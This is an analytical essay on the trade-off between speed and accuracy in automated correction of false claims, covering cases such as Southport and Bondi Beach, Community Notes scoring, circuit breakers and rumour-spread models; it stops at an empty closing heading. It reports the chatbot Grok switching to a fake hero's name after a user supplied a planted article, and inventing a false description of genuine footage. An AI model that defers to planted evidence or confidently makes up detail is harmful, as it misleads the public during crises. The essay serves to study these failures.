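# Speed Against Accuracy in Automated Correction of False Claims

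## What an automated correction system can get wrong

Automated correction uses software to find false claims in public posts and tell readers that the claims are false. It extends fact-checking, in which journalists test public claims against evidence. Here, a correction is any message shown to readers that marks a claim as false or misleading, whether a person or software wrote it. Social media readers now see corrections from three main sources. Professional fact-checkers, at organisations such as PolitiFact in the United States, investigate a claim and publish an article with a verdict. Community Notes, a programme on X (formerly Twitter), lets contributors propose notes on posts, and X shows a note publicly only when raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Chatbots such as Grok, the assistant on X, answer within seconds when a user tags them under a post and asks whether it is true.

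Software can draft a correction moments after a post appears, but it has done much less to shorten the wait for evidence. The draft's accuracy depends on what people have published by then, and the post keeps gaining readers while the program waits.

### One false name, hour by hour

On 29 July 2024, a 17-year-old attacked a children's dance class in Southport, in north-west England, and killed three girls. Within hours, posts on X falsely named the attacker as "Ali al-Shakati". *From rumours to riots* (2024), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that tracks extremism, traces how the name spread. The user who seems to have been the first to post it also claimed that the man was an asylum seeker who had come by boat the year before and was on an "MI6 watch list". The website Channel3 Now then published the name in an article, and the accounts that cited it included one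 with 2.8 million followers.

If a program had tried to check the name that Monday evening, it would have found the posts and an article that looked like news. It would have found no official denial, because the police had not yet issued one and the law barred them from publishing a minor's real name. The only clue was in the claim, which mentioned MI6, although MI6 works abroad and MI5 handles domestic terrorism. A careful program could have answered that nobody had confirmed the name, but it could not have shown that the name was wrong.

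Police made a correction possible shortly after midday on Tuesday, about a day after the attack, in a statement quoted in The Independent's *How lies and disinformation about Southport knife attack suspect led to riots*: "This name is incorrect". By 3pm ISD had counted more than 30,000 mentions of the name on X, from over 18,000 accounts. At about 7.45pm a crowd attacked a mosque in the town. About nine hours after the police denial, TikTok's search function was still suggesting the false name to users. By 9 August, false or unfounded claims about the attacker had drawn 155 million impressions on X, according to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025). That figure counts every time a post was displayed, so one person can account for many impressions, and it includes claims other than the false name.

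The evidence in this case went from almost nothing to conclusive in a single step, while the audience kept growing. A correction on Monday evening would have caught the claim early but been based on a guess. By waiting until one o'clock on Tuesday, the system could have cited the police, but only after thousands of accounts had shared the name.

### Where delay and error come in

*Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) breaks automated fact-checking into three steps: spotting claims worth checking, finding evidence, and predicting whether the claim is true. Systems that explain themselves add a fourth step, writing a justification. A system that publishes corrections needs a fifth, in which a person or program decides whether to publish the result. Each step can add delay and introduce its own kinds of error.

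Fact-checkers can't check every post, so they choose which ones to check, usually by reach. Professional organisations check only posts that they expect to have a significant impact or that people have already shared widely, according to *Taxonomy of Risks on Automated Fact-Checking Systems Considering its Propagation* (2026). The second criterion causes a delay, because a claim has to spread before it qualifies. A chatbot avoids that delay, but it checks only the claims users bring to it.

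A system can also check the wrong claim. On the night of 2 June 2026, the Associated Press's automated feed of results in the Los Angeles mayoral primary added new votes for one group of candidates a minute before it added those for another group, which included the conservative challenger Spencer Pratt. Screenshots from that minute seemed to show an update of some 24,000 votes with none for Pratt, and people shared them as "proof" of a stolen election. DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, found that X's own AI tool for drafting Community Notes confirmed the screenshot in the original viral post. The screenshot did match what news sites had briefly displayed, but the claim that mattered, that Pratt had received no votes, was false. The full update gave him 21,870, more than either main rival, according to McCullough's (2026) PolitiFact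 check, *No, Spencer Pratt didn't get zero votes*. The tool later changed its note to give accurate information.

An automated correction system may fail to find the evidence it needs, especially when a claim is new. If a post repeats a claim that someone has already checked, a program can recognise the match and reuse the old work. *From Articles to Premises* (2026) describes a way to extract evidence from published fact-checks so that it can be used on later variants of the same claim. For a claim that is an hour old, there is no earlier work to reuse. *LiveFact* (2026), a benchmark for detecting fake news, allows for this in its scoring. A true claim can be labelled "Ambiguous" at an early cut-off date, and a program that calls it true at that point is marked wrong because no human expert could have known. Waiting does not help with every claim. In the tests reported in *CAAFC* (2026),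 some claims about a particular person or company could be settled only with internal information that had never reached the open web.

An automated correction system can also rely on planted evidence. On 14 December 2025, gunmen attacked a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney, and at about 6.45pm a bystander, Ahmed al-Ahmed, wrestled a gun from one of them. By 9.46pm, according to Startup Daily's *How AI played a central role in spreading misinformation* (2025), an article circulating on X credited the act to a fictitious IT professional, "Edward Crabtree". Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, estimates that by about 11pm a television network had identified al-Ahmed and expert sources had called the website a fake. The better evidence was therefore already public at 12.25am, when Grok first named Crabtree as the hero in reply to a user. In one exchange that Information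 Age describes, Grok first gave the right name, then switched to the wrong one after a user supplied the text of the fake article. Its later answers varied, and at 4am it still sometimes named Crabtree.

Some evidence is available in the first minutes of a new story. Schenk (2025) looked up the website's registration in *FAKE Site Said IT Professional 'Edward Crabtree' Disarmed Bondi Beach Shooter* and found it dated from the day of the attack. A program can do the same lookup in seconds. A new website may carry a true report, so the result discredits the source without disproving the claim, but it would have been reason enough for Grok to hold back.

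When the evidence is thin, the honest verdict is often that nobody knows yet, but chatbots seldom say so. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected X users' requests for Grok to verify posts and sorted the answers they recovered. Across 24,439 posts, Grok declined to give a verdict on 2.1%, gave a mixed verdict on another 20%, and called the rest true or false.

A wrong verdict is worse when it comes with fluent detail. EBU Spotlight's *The Bondi Beach terror attack* reports that Grok, when asked about the genuine footage of al-Ahmed, described it as an old clip of a man climbing a palm tree in a car park, and mentioned a falling branch and a damaged car. X users then attached a note correcting Grok's answer, according to AAP FactCheck's *Misinformation exploits confusion, grief after Bondi attack*. Readers often have little basis for judging such an answer. In the sample that Wack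 and Warren coded, only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link; most of the others referred only to unnamed reports or searches.

Deciding whether to show a note is usually the slow step on Community Notes. Only 14% of proposed notes ever appear, and they take more than 26 hours, according to a summary of a conference talk on Snurb (2026), a media researcher's blog. The step can also fail altogether, as it did with the vote-count rumour. DiResta found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim and had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes debunked the claim and had plenty of ratings, but X showed none of them because the raters split along party lines.

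Professional fact-checkers also take time to reach a verdict. The posts that PolitiFact examined date from 4 June, and its verdict is dated 8 June, the same day it exchanged emails with the Associated Press. Yet the decisive evidence appeared one minute after the error. The Miami Herald's *How a simple mix-up fueled false conspiracies about LA vote count* (2026), reprinted from the Los Angeles Times on 5 June, reports the political scientist Justin Grimmer's view that the check required only finding the data feed and looking at the updates.

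### Four outcomes, and lateness

When an automated system checks a claim, there are four possible outcomes. It can rightly correct a false claim, rightly leave a true claim alone, miss a false claim and leave it uncorrected, or publish a false correction. A false correction either wrongly disputes a true claim or replaces one falsehood with another.

Grok's answers about Crabtree were damaging false corrections because users typically requested them to contradict posts that had correctly named al-Ahmed. The vote-count rumour was a missed claim on all 29 posts, even though 51 accurate notes existed behind the scenes. Misses are common. In October 2026, the news-rating company NewsGuard found that Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1% of the false claims it examined about the US midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods,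 study says* (2026).

Even the fourth outcome has a drawback. Readers doubt true posts as well as false ones, but Wack and Warren point out that X's rules do not allow a note to appear under a post to confirm that it is accurate. A doubter therefore cannot tell from the lack of a note whether contributors have checked the post and found it accurate or nobody has looked at it.

Lateness does not fit neatly into this scheme because it comes in degrees. A late correction is accurate but appears after much of the claim's audience has seen the claim. If a post will eventually draw a million views and the correction appears after 800,000 of them, it can accompany at most the last 200,000, and earlier readers who never return to the post will not see it. If the delay is long enough, the claim has, for practical purposes, been missed. Hours alone are a poor measure of lateness, because a six-hour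 delay may matter little for a rumour that spreads slowly over a month and a great deal for one that dies out overnight.

### Precision and base rate

How many false corrections a system publishes depends on its accuracy and on what share of the posts it checks are false. If 5% of 10,000 posts are false, a checker that is right 90% of the time on both false and true posts would correct 450 false posts and publish false corrections to 950 true ones.

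| | Checker corrects it | Checker leaves it alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False posts | 450 (rightly corrected) | 50 (missed) | 500 |
| True posts | 950 (falsely corrected) | 8,550 (rightly left alone) | 9,500 |
| All posts | 1,400 | 8,600 | 10,000 |

The checker publishes 1,400 corrections, of which 450 are right, so its precision (the share of its corrections that are right) is 32%. Any one correction is therefore more likely to be wrong than right, even though the checker judged nine posts in ten correctly. True posts far outnumber false ones, so the tenth of true posts that it wrongly corrects (950) is larger than the number of false posts it catches (450).

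Now suppose half of the 10,000 posts are false. The same checker corrects 4,500 of the 5,000 false posts and 500 of the 5,000 true ones, so 90% of its corrections are right. Only the base rate, the share of checked claims that are false, has changed.

Both situations can arise in practice. A program that scans everything on a platform probably works at a low base rate of false claims. The rate is much higher for a chatbot that answers questions about posts somebody already doubts. When Grok gave a true or false verdict in the sample from Wack and Warren, it judged 51.4% of the posts true and nearly half false. Those figures include Grok's mistakes, but a second AI system, Perplexity, judged 50.2% true on a smaller sample. To judge how far to trust a system's corrections, a reader therefore needs to know what kind of post it was checking as well as how accurate it was.

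An operator can raise a system's precision by requiring more certainty before it publishes a correction. Suppose that 5% of 10,000 posts are false, and that a stricter checker corrects 60% of the false posts and 1% of the true ones. It publishes 300 right corrections and 95 wrong ones, which raises precision from 32% to 76%, but the number of false claims it misses rises from 50 to 200. Waiting for more evidence also raises precision, but more readers see the post and leave before the correction appears.

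Someone has to decide how fast or cautious each system that publishes corrections should be. That means judging whether the false corrections that come with speed do more harm than the late corrections and missed claims that come with caution. The answer may differ between a rumour about a killer's name and a misread vote count.

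## Four answers to the question of which error costs more

Researchers who measure how posts spread on X tend to think that late corrections do the most harm. Professional fact-checkers and the engineers who built Community Notes worry more about publishing corrections that are wrong or that readers find unfair. Others would rather avoid the choice by warning readers before a false claim reaches them or by slowing its spread while somebody checks it.

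Few people hold only one of these views. The Community Notes team counts speed among the problems it set out to solve, and the researchers who complain about slow notes do not ask for careless ones. They differ over which error to accept when they cannot avoid both.

### Lateness costs most

This argument rests on how quickly people share posts. Renault, Restrepo-Amariles and Troussel-Clément (2024) found in *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts* that about half of a post's retweets come in its first five hours. The notes in their data roughly halved retweeting once they appeared, but because they took about 15 hours to arrive, they cut total retweets by only about 16%. "The quicker the intervention, the greater its overall effect," they write, and conclude that notes may be too slow to do much about the spread of misleading posts.

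Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, compared engagement before and after X opened the programme to the public. They found no significant drop and also blamed delay. Renault and colleagues objected that the comparison used each post's final totals, so it could not isolate what happened once a note appeared. All three critics then joined Chuai on *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024), which tracked reposts minute by minute. They found that notes work well once readers can see them, and concluded that community fact-checking has to become faster.

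Some of the delay comes from the programme's design, because too few of the people needed to rate a note see the post until it has spread. Chuai, Tian and colleagues call this the "post-diffusion dilemma". They suggest using software to find new posts that are probably misleading and send them to contributors, who could then write and rate notes sooner.

None of these researchers concludes that a rough correction in the first hour beats a sound one the next day. That conclusion depends mostly on the further assumption that a hurried correction would work about as well as the slow ones they measured. When Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues estimated how much more notes would help if they appeared two hours after a post, they moved the existing notes to an earlier time and left their quality unchanged. Those notes had all passed X's rating process. A hurried note would be wrong more often, and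 if a wrong note puts readers off sharing as effectively as a right one does, it limits the spread of a true post. Speed makes this worse, because an early false correction also reaches more people than a late one.

The Community Notes team argues instead that its critics judge the speed of notes against the wrong timescale. In *The Making of Community Notes*, an interview with Baxter, Coleman and colleagues from November 2024, the interviewer raised a finding that a post collects half its views in about 80 minutes. Jay Baxter, an engineer on the programme, replied that the figure describes all posts, most of which attract little attention, and that viral posts, which are the ones that usually get notes, last many times longer. The posts that Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues tracked took about six hours to collect half of their reposts, which partly supports Baxter. But the median note took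 18 hours to appear, so the case against slow notes holds even on the longer timescale.

### False corrections cost most

The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) sets standards for fact-checkers around the world. The introduction to its code of principles warns that fact-checks that lack sources or take sides can reduce trust in journalists and experts and end up "polluting public understanding". On this view, a bad fact-check misinforms readers about the claim it checks and also makes them less willing to believe later checks that may be right.

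The resulting rules take time to follow. Under IFCN's *The commitments of the Code of Principles*, members must check the key elements of a claim against more than one named source, unless only one relevant source exists, and should try to contact whoever made the claim. The *Code of Standards* of the European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN) also requires members to have someone other than the author edit each investigation before publication, and to take care not to overstate their conclusions. Neither network's rules on method set a deadline, though the IFCN's provide that a claimant who is slow to reply should not hold up the check. The EFCSN does require fact-checkers to correct their own mistakes promptly, add a note to the original article and, if the mistake changes the conclusion, send the correction out through the same channels as the original.

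While the codes govern the evidence behind a correction, X's Community Notes algorithm looks for agreement among people who usually disagree. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) introduced the algorithm in *Birdwatch*, a paper that uses the programme's original name. They wanted notes that improve readers' understanding and that people of differing politics find helpful. They put precision ahead of recall, which here means the share of good notes that get through, because showing low-quality notes more widely would bring "risks to our community and reputation", as quoted in *Community Notes by X*, an essay about the algorithm.

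Keith Coleman, who leads the programme, goes further and argues that even a correct note can do harm if readers feel it is unfair or biased, because it may reduce their trust in the whole system. In the pilot the team concentrated entirely on quality and left speed for later. Baxter adds that people who disagree on most things tend to agree only on accurate notes, so requiring their agreement is partly a check on the evidence.

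All of this depends on the assumption that one bad correction makes readers trust later good ones less. Coleman suggests this might happen but cites no evidence for it. If readers instead judge each note on its merits and soon forget the bad ones, a wrong note harms only the people who believe it, and a high bar protects much less than its designers think.

The bar also keeps out good notes, which is the most serious objection to it. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, explains how this happens. X's algorithm predicts each rating from how lenient the rater is and how well the note suits the rater's viewpoint. It credits the note with whatever helpfulness is left over, and a note needs a score of 0.40 to appear. While ratings are few, the algorithm pulls the score towards zero, as though every note had started with about nine ratings that count neither for nor against it. If a note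 has k ratings, and r is the average helpfulness left over, then

score = r × k / (k + 9)

With 10 ratings, r has to reach 0.76 before the note can appear, but with 100 ratings, 0.44 is enough. The rule stops a few lucky or coordinated ratings from getting a bad note published, but it also holds back good notes that few people have rated. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 waiting notes that had met every other requirement, and about a third of them would pass if further ratings matched the ones they already had. Of the older notes in that group, 44% received no more ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

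The designers can answer part of this without lowering the standard for showing a note. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025), which Coleman and Baxter co-wrote, proposes that AI programs write notes alongside people while human raters still decide which notes to show. That would shorten the wait for a note but not the wait for ratings. On the health posts in *Beyond the Crowd* (2025), the median first note took 10.4 hours to appear, and raters took another 7.2 hours to reach a verdict. Laprevotte would shorten the wait for ratings by publishing a note as soon as its ratings are stronger than those of several notes that X has already shown.

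A shortage of raters is not the only reason notes fail to appear. The accurate notes on the Los Angeles vote-count posts had plenty of ratings but failed because the raters split by party. Baxter says of notes without agreement across parties that "there's a limit to its usefulness", since they may not change anyone's mind. That may be true of convinced partisans, but undecided readers lost the correction too.

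### Act before the claim arrives

Prebunking means warning people about a claim, or about a manipulation technique, before they meet it. The psychologists Sander van der Linden, Jon Roozenbeek and Stephan Lewandowsky are among its best-known advocates. It can be accurate information given in advance, lessons in judging online sources, or a general warning. Chuai, Tian and colleagues give the example of TikTok, which put a banner with links to trustworthy sources on videos about COVID-19.

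This approach is attractive because someone who writes a warning a month early has time to check every word, whereas anyone who corrects a claim after it appears has to trade speed against evidence. False claims also come in familiar kinds, so a warning can cover claims that nobody has made yet. If readers learn to recognise the kind, they will be better prepared for the particular claim, and a delay of a few hours in correcting it will matter less.

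The Los Angeles rumour suits this approach well. Election officials could have explained the week before that vote counts reach news sites in batches and that a batch can look lopsided for a minute. Southport is much harder, because nobody could have warned the public about a false name before someone invented it. At most, someone could have warned people that names circulating in the first hours after an attack may be wrong.

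The case for prebunking therefore depends on whether people apply a general lesson to a particular claim they meet weeks later while scrolling. Chuai, Tian and colleagues accept that prebunking can build broad resistance but consider it inadequate against a specific claim that is going viral. Their objection is strong because a general warning does not tell readers which post to doubt. Someone who remembered the warning on that Monday evening in July would have had a reason not to share the name but no way to tell whether it was false.

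Prebunking has to improve discernment, which is how much more people believe true claims than false ones. An advocate could answer that it only needs to make people hesitate to share, since rumours then spread less, but people may hesitate over true posts as well. When 5% of posts are false, a warning that only makes people more suspicious leads them to doubt 19 true posts for every false one. If prebunking produces general scepticism, a tendency to disbelieve claims whether true or false, it does some of the same damage as a false correction.

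### Slow the claim, not the check

Like the critics of slow notes, Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, begin with the fact that most false claims spread in a brief burst of hours or days. But some checks cannot be done any faster. In their example, if someone alleges statistical irregularities in a vote count, a statistician has to gather and analyse the data. A platform could remove suspicious posts in the meantime, but removal limits freedom of expression and forces private companies to be "arbiters of truth".

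They therefore consider a milder tool, the circuit breaker, a temporary limit on how widely a platform spreads a post while somebody checks it. The platform might stop recommending posts on the topic, for example. Because this is less drastic than removal, a platform could do it on weaker evidence and therefore sooner. In their simulations of misinformation from the 2020 US election, a small cut in virality four hours into an episode reduced the total spread by nearly half.

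The plan makes sense only if slowing a post that turns out to be true does little harm. The simulations cannot test that, because they include only episodes that analysts had already identified as misinformation. On a live platform, nobody knows in the first hours which stories are misinformation.

The free-expression objection targets this weak point. A circuit breaker restricts lawful speech before anyone has shown it to be false. News also loses its value quickly, and a witness's video of an attack or advice to avoid a certain street matters most during the hours when the breaker would hold it back. Readers can see a Community Note and dispute it, but a platform can cut a post's reach without telling anyone, so the people affected may never find out. A government that wanted to bury an embarrassing story could press the platform to slow it "pending checks".

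Defenders can reply that a breaker takes away much less than removal does. The post stays up, followers can still read it, and the author can keep posting. The author loses only the platform's help in reaching strangers for a few hours, and platforms give and withhold that help all the time for commercial reasons. A breaker also attaches no verdict, so a true post that gets slowed carries no accusation, and the platform can lift the limit when the evidence comes in. To address secrecy, the platform could notify the author, publish a log of every use, and let the limit lapse after a fixed number of hours.

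That is a good reply for a small, short limit, but it leaves open what should trigger the breaker. If any fast-growing post triggers it, the platform makes no judgement about content, and most of what it slows will probably be true. If only posts that look false trigger it, the platform slows fewer true ones, but somebody has to judge the claim early and on thin evidence, which the breaker was supposed to make unnecessary. The strongest defence is that a mistake at this stage is easier to undo than a false correction, although the time a true post loses cannot be restored.

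### The facts in dispute

Part of the disagreement is about values, such as how much weight free expression deserves. The rest turns on five questions of fact.

- How fast does a false claim use up its audience? If most readers arrive in the first hour or two, human raters will nearly always be late, and only software or an earlier warning can help those readers. If people keep arriving for a day, X can better afford its high bar. The answer also depends on whether one follows a single post or the claim. X can show a note about an image on every copy of that image, as Baxter points out, so a note that is too late for the first post may be early for the tenth.

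- What can a late correction still repair? The researchers who argue for speed mostly count reposts, and a note cannot undo those. It may still prompt the author to delete the post. It may also change what earlier readers believe, if it reaches them, and X does notify people who engaged with a post that later received a note. How much good this does depends on the strength of the continued influence effect, the tendency of a retracted claim to go on shaping people's reasoning after they have accepted the retraction.

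- What does a wrong correction do? It may mislead only the people who believe it, or it may make readers distrust corrections in general, as the IFCN fears. The EFCSN's rules assume that fact-checkers can repair much of the damage by reaching the same readers again. If people cling to a mistaken correction as they do to a false claim, the repair will be incomplete.

- Does prebunking work at scale? Participants in an experiment see the warning because researchers put it in front of them. A platform has to catch people who are looking for something else, and they have to remember the lesson when it matters.

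- How accurate are the fast systems? If they are nearly as accurate as the slow ones, there is little reason to wait. Comparing them is awkward, because the usual yardstick on X is how helpful raters find a note. X's algorithm marks notes down when few people have rated them, as *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), a field evaluation of AI-written notes, points out, so a good note can score badly because it came at the wrong time.

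## How much of a false claim's audience is left when a correction arrives

A correction can prevent only the reposts that have not yet happened. If s is the share of a claim's reposts still to come when the correction appears, and c is the fraction of those that the correction prevents, then

share of all reposts prevented = c × s

Researchers have found that Community Notes cut later reposts by around half. A note that cuts them by 46% prevents 23% of all reposts if half are still to come when it appears, but only about 9% if a fifth are.

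The value of c is usually larger than the share of readers whom the correction deters from reposting, because some of their followers would have reposted the claim too. The size of this effect depends on how the claim spreads, which mathematicians began to model in the 1960s.

### Rumours that run out of listeners

Daryl Daley and David Kendall published the classic model of a rumour in the mid-1960s. They divided a population into ignorants, who have not heard the rumour; spreaders, who pass it on; and stiflers, who have heard it but no longer pass it on. People meet at random, and three rules govern what happens:

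- When a spreader meets an ignorant, the ignorant hears the rumour and becomes a spreader.
- When two spreaders meet, both realise that the rumour is old news and become stiflers.
- When a spreader meets a stifler, the spreader becomes a stifler too.

In 1973 Daniel Maki and Maynard Thompson changed the second rule. In their version one person contacts the other, as in a phone call, and only the caller loses interest. In a large population both versions lead to the same equations. If x is the share of people who are ignorant and y the share who are spreaders, then

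rate of change of x = −xy

rate of change of y = xy − y(1 − x) = y(2x − 1)

In this model, a spreader who meets someone who hasn't heard the rumour turns them into a spreader, and a spreader who meets anyone else stops spreading it. The number of spreaders therefore grows while more than half the population hasn't heard the rumour, and falls after that. If x is the share of the population that hasn't heard it and y is the share spreading it, dividing the rate of change of y by that of x and integrating gives y = 2(1 − x) + ln x. The rumour dies when y returns to zero, at x ≈ 0.20, so about a fifth of the population never hears it even if nobody corrects it.

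The number of spreaders peaks when half the population has heard the rumour. Without a correction, 80% eventually hear it, so 63% of the eventual audience has already heard it by the peak. A correction that silenced every spreader at that point would keep only the other 37% from hearing it. A weaker correction might persuade half of the people who hear the rumour not to spread it. The number of spreaders then changes at the rate y(1.5x − 1). With this correction in place from the start, 58% of people hear the rumour instead of 80%, a reduction of 27%. If the correction arrives at the peak, 75% still hear it, a reduction of about 6%.

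Unlike the people in these models, X users do not mix evenly. One account may reach millions of readers while most reach very few, and a repost can keep attracting readers after the person who made it has lost interest. Later models start from the cascade, the chain of reshares that carries a post to people who do not follow its author.

### Cascades and the clock

In the simplest cascade model, a branching process, each post leads to an average of R reposts, those lead to R² more, and so on. R is the reproduction number that epidemiologists use for infections. If R is below 1, the cascade dies out after an average of 1/(1 − R) posts, including the original. If R is above 1, it can keep growing until it runs short of new people.

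Small changes in R matter most when R is close to 1. At R = 0.5 an average cascade has 2 posts, and cutting R by 10% reduces that to 1.82, a 9% drop. At R = 0.9 the average is 10 posts, and the same cut reduces it to 5.3, a 47% drop.

A branching process counts generations of reposts and ignores hours, so it cannot show how much of the audience is left at three in the afternoon. The self-exciting point process, which the statistician Alan Hawkes introduced in 1971, adds a clock. Seismologists use it for aftershocks, because each earthquake makes further ones more likely for a while. For reposts it can take this form:

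rate of new reposts = sum, over every earlier post in the cascade, of R × f(age of that post)

Here f describes how quickly a post stops attracting reposts as it ages. A correction lowers R for everyone who sees the claim from then on, including people who come across an old repost.

Suppose that R is 0.5 and that the rate at which each post draws reposts halves every two hours. If a claim is now drawing 100 reposts an hour, the existing posts will draw about 290 more, and further reposts of those will bring the total to about 580. The number of reposts so far does not affect this estimate, so a claim with 10,000 reposts and one with 500 will draw the same number of further reposts if both are now gaining 100 an hour. A large total can therefore be a poor sign of how urgent a correction is.

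The same calculation helps connect two measurements of Community Notes. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) reports that X ran a randomised test at the start of the programme and found that notes made users 25–34% less likely to like or repost a misleading post. The paper's own study of the live platform found a larger fall, of 46.1%, in reposts made after a note appeared. If each reader is 30% less likely to repost, the 580 future reposts in the example become about 310, a fall of 46%. With R at 0.5, X's range of 25–34% corresponds to a fall of 40–51%. The match depends on the value of R and does not prove that R is 0.5 on X, but it shows that both results can be right.

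### Why a cut of 10% can remove nearly half the posts

Bak-Coleman and colleagues built their simulations of the 2020 US election on a cascade model with a clock. They started from 430 incidents, each a distinct false or misleading story, and picked out the bursts of activity on Twitter. Their model fitted 454 of these bursts, with about 10.5 million posts. It moves forward in steps of five minutes:

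expected posts = exp(α + β × virality)

virality = (virality one step earlier × a fading factor) + log(followers of the accounts that have just posted)

The researchers estimated α, β and the rate of fading separately for each burst. They then re-ran the bursts with various interventions.

The simulation of removal set all later posts to zero. Removing a story 30 minutes into its burst cut total posts by 93.8%, and removing it after four hours cut them by 55.6%. Because removal stops all further posting, these figures are also the shares of posts still to come, and so they estimate s. Both times are measured from when posting takes off, which can be well after the first person makes the claim.

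More surprisingly, a circuit breaker that cut virality by only 10% after four hours reduced total posts by 45.3%, about four-fifths of the reduction from complete removal at the same hour. Most of this effect follows from the equations.

Virality is calculated from logarithms of follower counts, so a 10% cut in virality is much more than a 10% cut in people reached. If accounts with a million followers between them post in one step, they add log(1,000,000), or 13.8, to virality. Nine-tenths of that is 12.4, the logarithm of about 251,000. In the model, the "10%" breaker therefore has the same effect on new posts as hiding them from three-quarters of the followers. The paper's results for nudges, which are prompts that make people less willing to share, are consistent with this. The paper simulates a 10% nudge by removing a tenth of each account's followers. Although this nudge worked from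 the first minute, it cut total posts by only 26.4%. Even a 20% nudge cut them by only 40.3%, less than the breaker that started four hours late.

Because the model is exponential, the same percentage cut in virality removes a larger share of posts from bigger stories. Suppose α is 0 and β × virality is 5, so the model predicts 148 posts in five minutes. Cutting virality by a tenth reduces that to 90, a drop of 39%. For a small story, where β × virality is 2, the same cut reduces the number from 7.4 to 6.0, a drop of 18%.

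The simulation also repeats the cut, multiplying virality by 0.9 at every five-minute step, and part of each step's virality carries over to the next. If the carried-over figure is the reduced one, a story that would have kept 90% of its virality from step to step keeps only 81%. With a steady stream of new posts, its virality settles 53% below the level it would reach without the cut, rather than the 10% below it would settle at if the unreduced figure carried over.

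A platform that cut a topic's reach by a tenth should not expect posts about it to halve. The removal figures are much safer to use, because they depend mainly on when people posted. The model reproduced the observed totals well, but that does not test its predictions for an intervention nobody has tried. It also leaves out bursts that news coverage may have driven, such as the false stories about Dominion voting machines, because they could not be explained by the followers of the accounts that posted.

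Bak-Coleman and colleagues doubt that any single measure would be enough at a realistic scale, since a platform would act on only some of the false stories in time. They prefer a modest combination of measures. In their simulation, they combined a 10% nudge, bans on repeat spreaders, and circuit breakers on 5% of content after two hours, with a fifth of that content later removed. Together, these cut total posts by 53.3%. The bans do not depend on fast checks, because a platform can identify repeat spreaders weeks after their posts.

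### The readers most likely to believe come early

Counting posts treats every reader alike, but a false claim does more harm when it reaches someone ready to believe it. In *Measuring receptivity to misinformation at scale on a social media platform* (2024), Tokita, Aslett and colleagues estimated the number of such readers. They took 139 of the most popular US news articles from the winter of 2019–20, of which professional fact-checkers rated 102 true and 37 false or misleading. For each article, they collected the Twitter accounts that shared the link and the followers of those accounts, and asked roughly 90 Americans within 48 hours of publication whether the article was true.

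The study combined its exposure and survey data by political leaning. If an article reached 100 liberals and 100 conservatives, and 40% of the liberals and 10% of the conservatives in the survey believed it, that made 50 receptive readers. By this method, the average false article reached half of its receptive audience within three hours and 60.8% within six. People who saw a false article in its first hour were somewhat more likely to believe it (42.8%) than those who first saw it a day later (37.7%). A late correction therefore misses a larger share of believers than of viewers.

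The researchers could not see who had read a tweet, so they assumed that all of an account's followers saw its tweets after a random delay averaging about two hours. Some of the speed in their results comes from that assumption. Twitter's feed at the time also consisted mostly of posts from accounts the user followed. X's current feed recommends many posts by strangers, which may keep a post in circulation for longer.

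Tokita and colleagues then simulated what a platform might do about the 37 false articles. Making tweets with the link 75% less likely to appear in people's feeds cut exposure among receptive readers by 68.2% if the platform acted at once, by 60% or more if it acted within an hour, and by 25% or less if it acted after ten hours. Labels did less even without a delay. The researchers assumed, from earlier experiments, that a fact-check label makes people 25% less likely to retweet an article and 17% less likely to believe it. Together these effects reduced the number of receptive readers by 22.4%, mostly through the fall in belief.

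Reducing retweets did little in other tests too. Extra steps that made users 75% less likely to retweet a false article cut receptive exposure by only 16.5%, whereas Bak-Coleman and colleagues got a 26.4% reduction from a 10% nudge. In Tokita's data, accounts with large followings often posted the link themselves, so many people saw it without any retweet. In the election model, every post helps generate later ones, so a small reduction compounds.

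How much a correction achieves by discouraging reposts depends on whether a claim spreads mainly through long chains or through a few large accounts. Slaughter and colleagues' data fit the second pattern better. They estimated that the average post that received a note would have had 2,234 reposts without it. About 1,571 of these would have been at one level of the cascade, usually the first, where people repost directly from the author. Notes also seemed to work better further down the chain. After a note, cascades became shallower than their smaller size alone would explain, which suggests that notes influence readers who do not follow the author more than they influence followers.

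### The price of slowing true stories

Bak-Coleman's and Tokita's simulations cover only stories that people had already found to be false, so neither measures the harm of slowing true ones. Tokita and colleagues suggest that future simulations weigh the true news an intervention affects against the false news it stops.

Their data show that wrongly limiting true articles could do a lot of harm. The 102 true articles reached receptive readers, those ready to believe them, about 375 million times, or 3.7 million times each, counting each reader once per article. The 37 false ones did so about 5.8 million times, or some 157,000 times each. Wrongly limiting one average true article would keep it from as many receptive readers as a platform would protect by limiting 23 average false ones. The ratio would be smaller for ordinary posts, because the sample includes the most popular mainstream articles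 of each day.

Platforms may be unable to identify false stories early from how they spread. *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) found that, among stories fact-checkers had examined, the false ones produced larger, deeper and wider cascades on Twitter than the true ones. *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (Juul and Ugander, 2021) reanalysed the same data and found that the differences in shape disappeared among cascades of equal size. False stories still had larger cascades, but a platform can see that a cascade is large only after many people have shared the story.

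Fast spread is also not a reliable sign that a story is false. In Tokita's sample, the average true article reached 78.2% of its receptive audience within six hours, compared with 60.8% for the average false one. The difference in how long they took to reach half of that audience was not statistically significant. Vosoughi and colleagues studied stories that fact-checkers had chosen to examine, while Tokita and colleagues studied the most popular articles of the day. A system that scans a whole platform sees a mix of stories closer to Tokita's sample, so fast growth is a poor reason for it to suspect a story.

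### What Community Notes prevent

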